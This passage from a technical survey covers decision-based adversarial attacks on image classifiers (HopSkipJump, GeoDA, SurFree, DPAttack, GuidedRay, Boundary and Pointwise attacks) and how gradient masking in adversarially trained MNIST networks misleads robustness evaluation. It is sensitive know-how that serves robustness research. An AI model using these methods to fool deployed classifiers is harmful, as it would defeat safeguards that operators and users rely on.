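The batch holds 100 directions at first and grows with √t. The binary search takes fewer queries, about 18 for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image. Because the search always stops slightly on the wrong-class side, +1 labels are more common than −1 labels, so the algorithm subtracts the average label before combining the directions. The ℓ∞ version uses only the sign of each component of the estimate and moves every pixel by the same amount.

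### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and colleagues prove a convergence theorem, but it assumes that the algorithm has the true gradient. It applies to two-class problems with a smooth score whose gradient never vanishes on the boundary. If each step equals the current distance times t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1, then

1 − r ≤ c · t^(q−1),

where r is the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient after t iterations, and c is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so in the end the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. (The algorithm itself uses q = ½, just outside this range.)

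Every point where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle is a stationary point, and the nearest boundary point is only one of them. In the earlier example of a strip with edges at distances 1 and 1.05, the perturbation to the farther edge also meets it at a right angle, so a search that starts beyond that edge will stay at that edge. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the minimum perturbation, even if the attacker has gradients.

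A second theorem concerns the bias of the estimate, which is the error that would remain however many directions the algorithm tested. Let S be the score whose sign decides φ. The cosine between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where d is the number of input values and L limits how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. On a flat boundary with a constant gradient, L is zero and so is the bias. On a curved one the bias shrinks with δ, and the factor d² explains why the algorithm sets δ in proportion to 1/d. But δ cannot be arbitrarily small. If it is smaller than the gap that the binary search leaves between x and the boundary, every query returns the same label.

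### How a noisy direction lengthens the perturbation

Even with a small bias, the estimate can still be inaccurate because the algorithm tests a limited number of random directions. The size of this random error is easiest to calculate for a flat boundary.

Let n be the normal, with length 1. The label at x + δu depends only on the sign of n·u, the component of u along the normal. After the algorithm has reversed the directions with a negative sign, every term contributes a positive amount |n·u|. In d dimensions this averages about √(2/(πd)), so B terms add up to about B√(2/(πd)) along the normal. The rest of each term is parallel to the boundary, has a length close to 1 and points in a random direction. These parts largely cancel, as the steps of a random walk do, and their sum has a length of only about √B. The cosine between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

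B√(2/(πd)) / √(2B²/(πd) + B) = 1/√(1 + πd/(2B)).

If the boundary is at distance D from the original, an attack that moves from the original in a direction with cosine c reaches the boundary after D/c. An inaccurate direction thus lengthens the perturbation by a factor of 1/c:

| Input values d | Queries B | Cosine | Distance relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
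| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 10,000 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 1.1 |

Each of these perturbations is the minimum perturbation plus a random component parallel to the boundary, which accounts for all of the excess and has length D√(πd/(2B)). With 10,000 queries on an ImageNet image, this component is 4.9 times as long as the minimum perturbation and makes up 96% of the total squared length. It does not help change the label, and because it is random, it looks like faint noise over the whole image. The full perturbation is at 78 degrees to the minimum one, so a decision-based perturbation can look almost unrelated to a white-box perturbation even when it includes the white-box perturbation as a component.

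Part of the random error comes from test directions that overlap. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the directions exactly perpendicular to one another and shows that the expected squared cosine is then (2(B − 1)/π + 1)/d. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, this lowers the factor from 2.4 to about 2.2. With 10,000 queries on ImageNet, the factor falls only from 5.0 to 4.9, because 10,000 random directions barely overlap in such a large space.

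Repeated iterations reduce the sideways component. HSJA adds each step to the current image and then shrinks the total perturbation, so the new perturbation mixes the old one with the latest estimate. The parts along the normal add up, while the random parts partly cancel because they point in different directions. With 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HSJA completes about 40 iterations, and its last batch contains about 650 directions. According to the formula, an estimate from 650 labels is 87 degrees from the normal and would be nearly useless alone.

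On a flat boundary, combining these estimates can do no better than making a single estimate from all the queries. That gives a rough best case of 3.6 times the minimum for 20,000 queries on ImageNet. On a curved boundary, iterating also lets the algorithm correct its direction as the point moves and the normal changes.

### Distances after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries

Chen and colleagues compared HSJA with the Boundary Attack on ordinary networks, using 1,000 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. These are median ℓ2 distances, with a residual network (ResNet) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

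| Dataset and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HSJA | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HSJA | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HSJA | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
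| | HSJA | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HSJA | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On MNIST, whose images have only 784 pixels, the two attacks end at almost the same distance, so HSJA's advantage there is that it needs fewer queries. On the larger images, HSJA is still well ahead at 20,000 queries, but neither attack has converged. On ImageNet, HSJA's distance was still falling when the experiment stopped at 25,000 queries. Its distance of 0.84 is six or seven times the medians that a tuned C&W attack and the Boundary Attack, with over a million queries, reached on another ImageNet ResNet, although those experiments used different images. A researcher who stopped at 20,000 queries would greatly overestimate the robustness of such a network.

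The gap between the two decision-based attacks is larger in ℓ∞ distance. On ImageNet, HSJA's median untargeted perturbation after 20,000 queries was 0.007, or just under two levels on the 256-level brightness scale. The Boundary Attack, which minimises the ℓ2 norm, had a median of 0.030.

The comparison with white-box attacks is less careful. Chen and colleagues quote an average ℓ2 distance of 0.33 for C&W on CIFAR-10 and find that targeted HSJA achieves a comparable distance after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. For ImageNet, they compare untargeted HSJA with targeted C&W, quoting a distance of 0.96 for C&W that HSJA matches after 10,000 to 15,000 queries.

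Both comparisons use medians for HSJA and averages for C&W. If an attack produced distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, the median would be 0.25 and the average 0.5, so the same attack could look twice as good judged by its median.

The ImageNet comparison also compares an untargeted attack with a targeted one. An untargeted attack can choose the nearest of 999 wrong classes, and in the table above this makes HSJA's distance at 20,000 queries 13 times smaller than in the targeted version. Targeted HSJA's distance of 10.95 is more than 11 times that of targeted C&W. For untargeted attacks, a better reference is the average of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner reported on another ImageNet network, which is well below HSJA's median of 0.84. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that targeted HSJA fails to match the white-box attacks on ImageNet within 25,000 queries.

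HSJA has a clearer advantage on models whose gradients are useless or nonexistent. On a distilled MNIST network, it succeeded on 99% of images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 after 50,000 queries, and on 86% after 1,000. Its results with 10,000 to 50,000 queries were comparable to C&W's, and distillation hardly slowed it down.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that first converted every MNIST pixel to black or white. With the cut-off at half brightness, HSJA reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000. Such a model has no gradient to estimate, and its boundary is made of flat faces and corners. HSJA still worked because the labels indicate, on average, the direction of the wrong class.

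### Searches that assume a flat boundary

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) relies on earlier findings that the boundaries of deep networks curve only slightly near ordinary images. It finds a boundary point and estimates the normal there from the labels of randomly perturbed points, much as HSJA does. An HSJA step keeps part of the old perturbation, but GeoDA discards it and searches from the original image along the estimated normal until the label changes. It then repeats the process at this new boundary point.

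On a flat boundary, GeoDA's distance is the minimum divided by the cosine of the angle between its latest estimate of the normal and the true normal, as in the derivation above. Errors from earlier iterations don't affect this distance, but the attack also doesn't reuse the labels from those iterations, so it matters how it divides its queries among them. Rahmati and colleagues derive an optimal division.

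The GeoDA paper also proves that the attack converges to the minimum ℓ2 perturbation if the curvature of the boundary is bounded. This guarantee is stronger than HSJA's, but it applies only to the piece of boundary where the search begins. In the earlier example, both edges of the strip are flat, but GeoDA would still end at 1.05 if it started on the farther edge.

The same framework covers other norms. For ℓ∞, GeoDA changes every pixel by the same magnitude and uses only the signs of the estimated normal, so a rough estimate can be good enough. In the linear example, the estimate (−0.71, −0.71) has the same signs as the true normal, so it gives the exact ℓ∞ minimum of 5/7, although its ℓ2 distance is 1% above the minimum.

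SurFree (2021) tries one direction after another instead of estimating the normal, and uses the geometry of the boundary to decide how far to move. A flat boundary again shows roughly how efficient this can be. Suppose each trial finds the nearest boundary point in the plane through the original image spanned by the current perturbation and one random direction. Early in the search, a trial raises the squared cosine by about 1/d on average, while a single label in HSJA's estimate raises it by about 2/(πd), or 0.64/d. A trial would have to use fewer than 1.6 queries to do better than HSJA, and finding the boundary within a plane normally takes more.

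CGBA, the curvature-aware geometric black-box attack of 2023, also searches in a plane, but along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Lines from any other point on the semicircle to the two ends of the diameter meet at a right angle. If the boundary is flat and the plane contains its normal, the nearest boundary point therefore lies on the circle. In the linear example, the circle through (2, 1) and (0.33, 1), centred at (1.17, 1), passes through the nearest boundary point, (1.4, 0.2). Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current boundary point is, so any new crossing the search finds is an improvement, even on a curved boundary.

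### Searching only smooth perturbations

Reducing d should also save queries, because it shrinks the factor √(1 + πd/(2B)). Rahmati and colleagues do this by drawing the test directions from a low-frequency subspace, built from the slowly varying patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG files use to represent images. QEBA (2020) applies similar restrictions to HSJA.

The saving has a price, because the true normal generally doesn't lie in the subspace. Let m be the dimension of the subspace and a the share of the normal's squared length inside it. On a flat boundary, the distance relative to the minimum becomes

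√(1 + πm/(2B)) / √a.

A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, and the full search ends at 6.6 times the minimum after 10,000 queries. Xu and colleagues use a subspace of 3 × 56 × 56 = 9,408 dimensions, for which the numerator is 1.57. The restricted search therefore does better if the subspace contains more than about 6% of the normal's squared length.

But the restricted search cannot get below 1/√a times the minimum. With a share of 25% and 10,000 queries, it ends at 3.1 times the minimum, less than half the distance of the full search. With a million queries, it ends at 2.0 times the minimum, while the full search reaches 1.2. Low-frequency search therefore suits an attacker with few queries, but a researcher who has many queries and wants the minimum itself should lift the restriction before the search ends.

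The perturbations also look different. An unrestricted search leaves fine noise that varies from pixel to pixel, while a low-frequency search leaves smooth patches of light and colour because its random component must be smooth. Neither texture shows where the model is sensitive, since most of the perturbation may still be parallel to the boundary.

### Current attacks and the distances they reach

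*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implemented 59 black-box attacks, 13 of them decision-based, in one software framework so that they could be compared. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, CISA, which combines the target model's labels with gradients from a substitute model, had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries for both targeted and untargeted attacks under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, QEBA and two other methods built on HSJA also shrank their perturbations quickly.

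Zheng and colleagues found that some images were hard for every attack. When they plotted slices of the input space around these images, the decision boundaries were far away. Untargeted ℓ∞ attacks also needed more queries per success on two newer networks, ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-B/16, than on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. A query budget that was large enough for an older network may therefore be too small for a newer one.

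Xu and colleagues tested 13 rival attacks and two of their own on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their ARS-OPT treats the distance to the boundary as a function of direction and reduces it by gradient descent, with label queries to estimate the gradient. It adds momentum, which means that it estimates the gradient at a point ahead of the current direction, based on the earlier steps. For a smooth convex function they prove that the error of an idealised version falls as 1/T² over T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for the older Sign-OPT. The distance to a network's boundary is generally not convex (the strip alone gives it two separate minima), so the measurements matter more than the proof. The following are average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on a convolutional network, Inception-v4, and a transformer, Swin:

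| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| QEBA (subspace) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H (subspace) | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
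| ARS-OPT-S (subspace) | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT (two substitute models) | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Restricting the search to a subspace brought a larger improvement than momentum did, cutting ARS-OPT's distance from 9.30 to 3.92 at 10,000 queries on Inception-v4. Substitute models helped most when few queries were available. On both networks, SurFree was ahead of HSJA at 2,000 queries but behind it at 10,000, and only the ranking at 10,000 agrees with the flat-boundary calculation. GeoDA beat HSJA on Inception-v4, but on Swin its distance at 10,000 queries was almost twice HSJA's, so a ranking from one network may not hold on another.

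Even the best of these distances are far from the minimum. An ℓ2 distance of 3.05 on Inception-v4 typically changes each pixel value by about one and a half brightness levels, which few people would notice. That distance is more than 20 times the medians of 0.12 to 0.14 that white-box attacks had reached by 2017 on the related Inception-v3, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the networks differ. At 10,000 queries, the attacks in the table are therefore unlikely to reveal that a white-box estimate is too high on an ordinary network of this size if the error is only moderate.

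Two attacks from 2026 aim instead to succeed within a fixed ℓ∞ budget using as few queries as possible. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, which chooses its first direction without any queries. It measures how strongly each frequency varies within the clean image, draws random noise with the same profile and keeps only the signs. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in this direction, compared with 0.363 for ordinary Gaussian noise. The attack then flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keeps the changes that bring the boundary closer. It takes the blocks from the starting pattern, whereas the older RayS divides the image into equal parts.

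Within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of ImageNet images after 50 queries and on 97.5% after 1,000, compared with 16.5% and 89.5% for RayS. Both reached 100% by 5,000 queries, so the newer DPAttack is faster but does not succeed on any images that RayS would miss at this budget. The budget is large for an ordinary network, at about seven times the median of 0.007 that HSJA reached in 2019.

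Such attacks perturb the image in blocks, moving every pixel value in a block up or down by the same amount. Liu and colleagues found that the largest components of the true gradient have a much finer structure. Among the top 2%, the sign typically changed after about one pixel in convolutional networks and about two in transformers. Large blocks can only partly match such a gradient, so the attack compensates with a larger perturbation.

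Targeted attacks remain harder than untargeted ones, and Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced much of the difficulty to the start of the search. They took the signs of the difference between an ImageNet image and a second image as a direction. Moving in that direction reached the chosen target class in 10% of cases when the second image belonged to that class, but in only 0.5% when it was unrelated. Their attack, GuidedRay, therefore rotates, crops and recolours an image of the target class to produce many starting directions. It tests each with one query until one reaches the target class, then refines that direction with the RayS search.

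After 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 images within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier attack tested. On two CIFAR-10 networks made robust by adversarial training or a related method, it succeeded on only 5.7% of images, and no other attack exceeded 1.3%. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 40% of images within a distance of 0.2, which is a fifth of the full brightness range and a far larger distance than a white-box attack needs on an ordinary network. With 30 images of the target class instead of one, the success rate rose to 77%.

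Both 2026 papers use HSJA as a baseline, but only one reports a result consistent with Chen and colleagues' earlier measurements. Yuan and colleagues measured a 51.8% success rate for HSJA on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.03, which agrees well with the median of 0.028 that Chen and colleagues reported for targeted attacks after 5,000 queries. Liu and colleagues measured 21% for untargeted HSJA on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at a distance of 0.05, also after 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues found a median distance of 0.017 in that setting, so the distance was well under 0.05 for at least half of their images. Differences in how the two ResNets were trained could explain part of the gap, as could a weaker implementation or different settings. Until someone runs both versions of HSJA on the same network, DPAttack's lead over RayS is better evidence of progress than its lead over HSJA.

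## An MNIST model on which decision-based attacks beat gradient attacks

On ordinary networks, decision-based attacks usually need many thousands of queries to come close to the distances that gradient attacks find. On an MNIST network that Mądry's group published in 2017, however, the Boundary Attack found perturbations less than a third as long in the ℓ2 norm as those from a standard iterative gradient attack. The Boundary Attack walks along the decision boundary using only predicted labels. Adversarial training had unintentionally masked the network's gradients, and later work traced the masking to a few simple filters in the first layer.

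### A network trained against changes of 0.3

Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on adversarial examples from PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly. With the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the strongest attack in the paper, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, reduced its accuracy to 89.3%. The best outside evaluation that Brendel and colleagues listed in 2019 lowered it only to 88.4%.

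Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD in the ℓ2 norm, which the training had not covered, and reported quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. They noted that perturbations of this size could confuse a person. For comparison, Goodfellow (2018) reports in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that among MNIST digits other than 1s, the closest pair from different classes was a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart. A classifier that labels both correctly must have a boundary between them, so at least one of the two is within 1.42 of it. Most digits are farther from other classes than this pair, but a typical distance above 4.5 was still high enough to be worth measuring again.

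Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, provided one. They ran many attacks on Mądry's network and on an ordinary convolutional network. When computing medians, they counted a failed attack as an infinite distance and an image that the network already misclassified as a distance of zero. These are the ℓ2 results, with the accuracy at a distance of 1.5 in brackets:

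| Attack | Ordinary network | Mądry's network |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack | 1.1 (13%) | 4.8 (88%) |
| DeepFool | 1.2 (18%) | 9.0 (91%) |
| Iterative attack, gradients estimated from scores | 1.1 (37%) | 3.4 (88%) |
| DeepFool, gradients estimated from scores | 1.3 (30%) | 5.1 (90%) |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 1.1 (14%) | 3.7 (94%) |
| Gaussian noise | 5.2 (96%) | 5.4 (96%) |
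| Boundary Attack | 1.2 (21%) | 1.4 (37%) |
| Smallest perturbation from any attack | 1.1 (8%) | 1.4 (35%) |

The gradient attacks and the Boundary Attack find similar distances on the ordinary network. On Mądry's network, the iterative gradient attack suggests that adversarial training made the typical distance more than four times as large, but the Boundary Attack shows that it rose only slightly. DeepFool did worse than random noise, which had a median distance of 5.4. Doing worse than noise is a clear sign that a gradient attack isn't working properly, and a researcher can check for this without running a decision-based attack.

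Both gradient attacks improved when Schott and colleagues replaced the exact gradient with an estimate. They changed each pixel slightly, observed how the scores changed, and tried several sizes of change. Such an estimate is normally a poor substitute for the exact gradient, but it may have helped here because larger changes to a pixel had effects that the slope at its original brightness did not predict.

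White-box attacks stronger than DeepFool and the iterative attack also did worse than the Boundary Attack. In Rony and colleagues' test of an MNIST model from Mądry's group, DeepFool, C&W and DDN together still left 67.3% accuracy at a distance of 1.5, compared with the 37% that the Boundary Attack alone left here.

### The Pointwise Attack

Schott and colleagues also introduced the Pointwise Attack, a decision-based attack for the ℓ0 norm. It first turns random pixels black or white until the network misclassifies the image. It then resets the changed pixels to their original values one at a time, keeping each reset only if the network still misclassifies the image. It repeats these passes until it can't reset any more pixels.

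For example, suppose a network changes its label whenever at least two of three black pixels, p, q and r, turn white. The initial noise has whitened all three, along with 57 pixels that don't affect the label. The attack resets those 57, and it can also reset p because q and r are still white. Resetting q or r would then restore the correct label, so the attack stops with two changed pixels.

This search is greedy, so it can miss a smaller solution. If whitening a fourth pixel, s, changed the label by itself, the attack might still reset s early, while p, q and r were white, and finish with two changed pixels instead of one. Running the attack several times with different noise reduces this risk.

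Adversarial training in the ℓ∞ norm made Mądry's network more fragile than the ordinary network in the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels. With ten runs, the Pointwise Attack needed to change a median of 9 of the 784 pixels to fool the ordinary network but only 4 to fool Mądry's. When the attack could change up to 12 pixels, accuracy was 19% on the ordinary network and 0% on Mądry's.

The attack also provides a check in other norms. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so a perturbation of four pixels has an ℓ1 norm of at most 4 and an ℓ2 norm of at most √4 = 2.

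### The same result on a second network

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained their own networks with Mądry's architecture, each against perturbations in one norm. They then attacked every network in all three norms, using 1,000 test images. For the ℓ1 norm they designed SLIDE, a version of PGD that changes many pixels in each step, because the standard ℓ1 step changes only one and is very slow. PGD and SLIDE ran for 100 steps with 40 restarts. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left:

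| Norm and limit | Attack | Ordinary | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 2 | PGD | 11.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| | C&W | 10.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| | Boundary Attack | 31.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
| | All three combined | 8.5% | 11.3% | 71.8% |
| ℓ1, 10 | SLIDE | 13.0% | 66.9% | 70.4% |
| | Pointwise Attack | 72.1% | 15.0% | 89.7% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | PGD | 0.0% | 91.1% | 0.4% |
| | Boundary Attack++ | 13.0% | 98.5% | 78.5% |

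With PGD alone, the ℓ∞-trained network appears more robust to ℓ2 perturbations than the ℓ2-trained network, at 78.1% against 74.7%. When the Boundary Attack is included, the figures fall to 11.3% and 71.8%, and the ℓ∞-trained network is hardly more robust in the ℓ2 norm than the ordinary one. C&W produced almost the same wrong result as PGD, so comparing the two white-box attacks would not have revealed the error.

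The ℓ1 results follow the same pattern. SLIDE left 66.9% of the images correctly classified, and the Pointwise Attack left 15.0%.

### Why the gradient does not help on black pixels

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. Mądry and colleagues had found that the first layer of their network used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so its output at any position depended on one pixel. The network then applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a pixel of brightness x, the result has the form ReLU(α(x − t)), which is zero until x passes the threshold t.

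Tramèr and Boneh give approximate values of α and t for one version of Mądry's network. The three filters respond to a single pixel as follows:

| Brightness x | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

At brightness 0, all three outputs are zero, and they stay zero if the pixel becomes slightly brighter, so the gradient through these filters is also zero. This is true of every black pixel, whether or not whitening it would help turn a 4 into a 9. The outputs begin to rise only after the brightness passes 0.3, and for an attack that starts at the original image, the gradient gives no information about which black pixels to brighten that far.

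An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can't take a black pixel past the threshold, so the filters protect the network against the perturbations it was trained on. An ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn four black pixels completely white, or take as many as 44 just past 0.3, but the attack has to concentrate the budget on the right pixels. If it spreads the budget evenly over all 784, each pixel changes by only 0.07 and the filters block the change on every black pixel. There are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels from 784, and the gradient at the original image is little help in choosing among them. Random restarts do not solve the problem, because a random perturbation of this length also spreads over the whole image.

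White pixels differ from black ones because all three filters are active at brightness 1 and have nonzero slopes. A gradient attack can therefore find which white pixels to darken but not which black pixels to brighten, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black.

The Boundary Attack starts from a noisy image in which many pixels are already brighter than 0.3, so it does not have to find which black pixels to brighten. It only has to find which bright pixels it can darken without restoring the correct label, and each query provides some information about that.

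To examine the failure, Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss on a plane through an original image, with one axis along PGD's perturbation and the other along a decision-based attack's. They published one example for the ℓ1 norm and one for the ℓ2 norm. In both, the loss rose in abrupt steps, and the decision-based attack had found an adversarial example in a direction orthogonal to PGD's. The orthogonality is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in 784 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. The steps are better evidence, because the threshold filters should produce them and a gradient on the flat part of a step does not show where the next rise is.

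Li and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training makes the gradients much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh object that this would not explain why PGD appears to work well in the ℓ∞ norm on the same network. The ℓ2 version of PGD also rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each step, so a small gradient would still be useful if it pointed in the right direction.

Mądry and colleagues could not reproduce the network's robustness by building filters like these into models by hand. A simple PGD attack fooled the resulting models on every test image.

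### Where the decision-based attacks did worse

Tramèr and Boneh used Boundary Attack++, an early version of HopSkipJumpAttack, as their decision-based check in the ℓ∞ norm. On the ℓ∞-trained network it found almost no adversarial examples, leaving an accuracy of 98.5%, compared with 91.1% for PGD and 99.1% on clean images. This result is little evidence that PGD's estimate was sound, because the same attack also missed most of the adversarial examples on the ℓ2-trained network, where it left an accuracy of 78.5% and PGD left 0.4%.

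On the ordinary network, the two decision-based attacks that had exposed the masking were weaker than the gradient attacks. In the ℓ2 norm, the Boundary Attack left 31.0% accuracy, about three times as much as PGD. In the ℓ1 norm, the Pointwise Attack left 72.1%, compared with 13.0% for SLIDE. Measuring the ordinary network with C&W and the ℓ∞-trained network with the Boundary Attack would have made the ℓ∞-trained one seem only slightly more robust, at 14.0% to 10.4%. Using the Boundary Attack on both would have made it seem much less robust, at 14.0% to 31.0%. The fairest comparison uses the most successful attack on each image, which gives 11.3% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 8.5% for the ordinary one.

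Another network in Schott and colleagues' experiments shows that thresholds can also hinder a decision-based attack. They trained and tested a convolutional network on images whose pixels were rounded to black or white at a cut-off of 0.5. The rounding step has no useful gradient, so they used a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. With this correction, DeepFool and the iterative gradient attack both reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.0, compared with 3.3 for the Boundary Attack.

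The shape of the boundary probably explains this failure. Suppose the label changes only if four black pixels all become white. Raising them to exactly 0.5 gives an ℓ2 distance of √(4 × 0.25) = 1.0. The best adversarial example then lies at a corner of the misclassified region, and a small random step keeps the label wrong only if it lowers none of the four pixels, which has probability 1/16. The Boundary Attack works best where the boundary is nearly flat and about half of such steps succeed. Mądry's filters respond gradually above their thresholds, so they need not create such sharp corners.

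A white-box attacker who knows from the architecture that a threshold blocks the gradient can replace that step when computing gradients. Schott and colleagues did this for the network with rounded inputs, but the standard attacks on Mądry's network used its gradients unchanged.

### Networks trained against several norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, repeated the test on another ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, with more attacks and ten restarts for most of them. At an ℓ2 distance of 2, accuracy was 79.6% under C&W, 68.8% under PGD, 63.9% under DDN and 18.2% under the Boundary Attack. At an ℓ1 distance of 10, accuracy was 61.8% under PGD and 5.3% under the Pointwise Attack. PGD was barely more effective than random black and white noise, which reduced accuracy to 62.1%.

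Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of including ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations in the training, but both networks still learned threshold filters. The first method trains on whichever perturbation raises the loss most for each image, and the second trains on the perturbations from all three norms. At an ℓ2 distance of 2, the networks' accuracies were 75.7% and 77.7% under PGD, but 59.7% and 64.6% under the Boundary Attack. This gap is much smaller than on the ℓ∞-trained network, but it means that training had lowered the loss partly by masking gradients. Adversarial training rewards a network for resisting the attack that generates its examples, and masking gradients is one way to resist a gradient attack.

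Maini and colleagues trained networks in the same two ways, which they called MAX and AVG, and added a third, multi steepest descent (MSD). Instead of running a separate PGD attack for each norm, MSD tries a step in each of the three norms at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. These are the accuracies at an ℓ1 distance of 10, followed by the accuracy under all attacks in all three norms:

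| Training | ℓ1 PGD | Pointwise Attack | All attacks, all norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 61.2% | 65.3% | 42.1% |
| AVG | 66.5% | 45.4% | 34.9% |
| MSD | 70.4% | 70.7% | 58.4% |

Of the three networks, the AVG network alone shows clear masking. But the MAX network avoided it only because Maini and colleagues strengthened the ℓ1 attack in its training and stopped after the fourth pass through the data. Longer training made it vulnerable to decision-based attacks. Nearly all the networks they trained while searching for good settings kept more than 50% accuracy under gradient attacks alone, and the Pointwise Attack caused most of the drop below 50%. A researcher who chose settings by gradient attacks would often have chosen a masked network.

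Threshold filters appeared in the ℓ∞-trained network and in many of the multi-norm ones, but not in networks trained only against ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations. In general, networks with these filters were more vulnerable to decision-based attacks. Maini and colleagues caution that the number of filters does not predict the amount of masking, and that a network with more of them can do better than one with fewer. The mechanism is convincing for the ℓ∞-trained networks, where the formula explains why the gradient disappears, but the evidence for networks trained against several norms is only a correlation.

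The problem also depends on the dataset. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a threshold at 0.3 discards little information about the digit. CIFAR-10 photographs contain every level of brightness, and in two tests on ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, gradient attacks were stronger than decision-based ones. Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE, a gradient attack, reduced accuracy to 19.4%, while the Pointwise Attack reduced it to 52.7%. In Maini and colleagues' ℓ2 test, PGD reduced accuracy to 59.0% and the Boundary Attack to 65.5%.

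Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ1 perturbations, and ℓ1 PGD missed much of its weakness in that norm. At an ℓ1 distance of 12, the network kept 69.1% accuracy under PGD but only 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack. The white-box attacks C&W and DDN did expose its weakness in the ℓ2 norm, where both left 0.1% accuracy at a distance of 0.5, compared with 2.3% under the Boundary Attack.

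### Following the boundary with gradients

The Boundary Attack may succeed on Mądry's network because it ignores gradients or because it searches along the decision boundary. The Brendel–Bethge attack, a white-box attack published in 2019 by the Boundary Attack's inventors and two colleagues, helps separate these explanations because it also follows the boundary but uses gradients.

The attack starts from the nearest image in the dataset that the model puts in a different class. A binary search of up to ten steps between this image and the original finds a point z near the boundary. At z, the algorithm computes b, the gradient of the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class. It then chooses the next step s by solving this problem:

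minimise ‖x − (z + s)‖p, subject to: b·s = c, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, and z + s is a valid image.

Here x is the original image, and the algorithm sets c so that the step would end on the boundary if the boundary were flat. The limit r keeps the step short enough for this approximation to be reasonable. Only r needs tuning, and changing it by a factor of 100 in either direction worsened the results by less than 15%.

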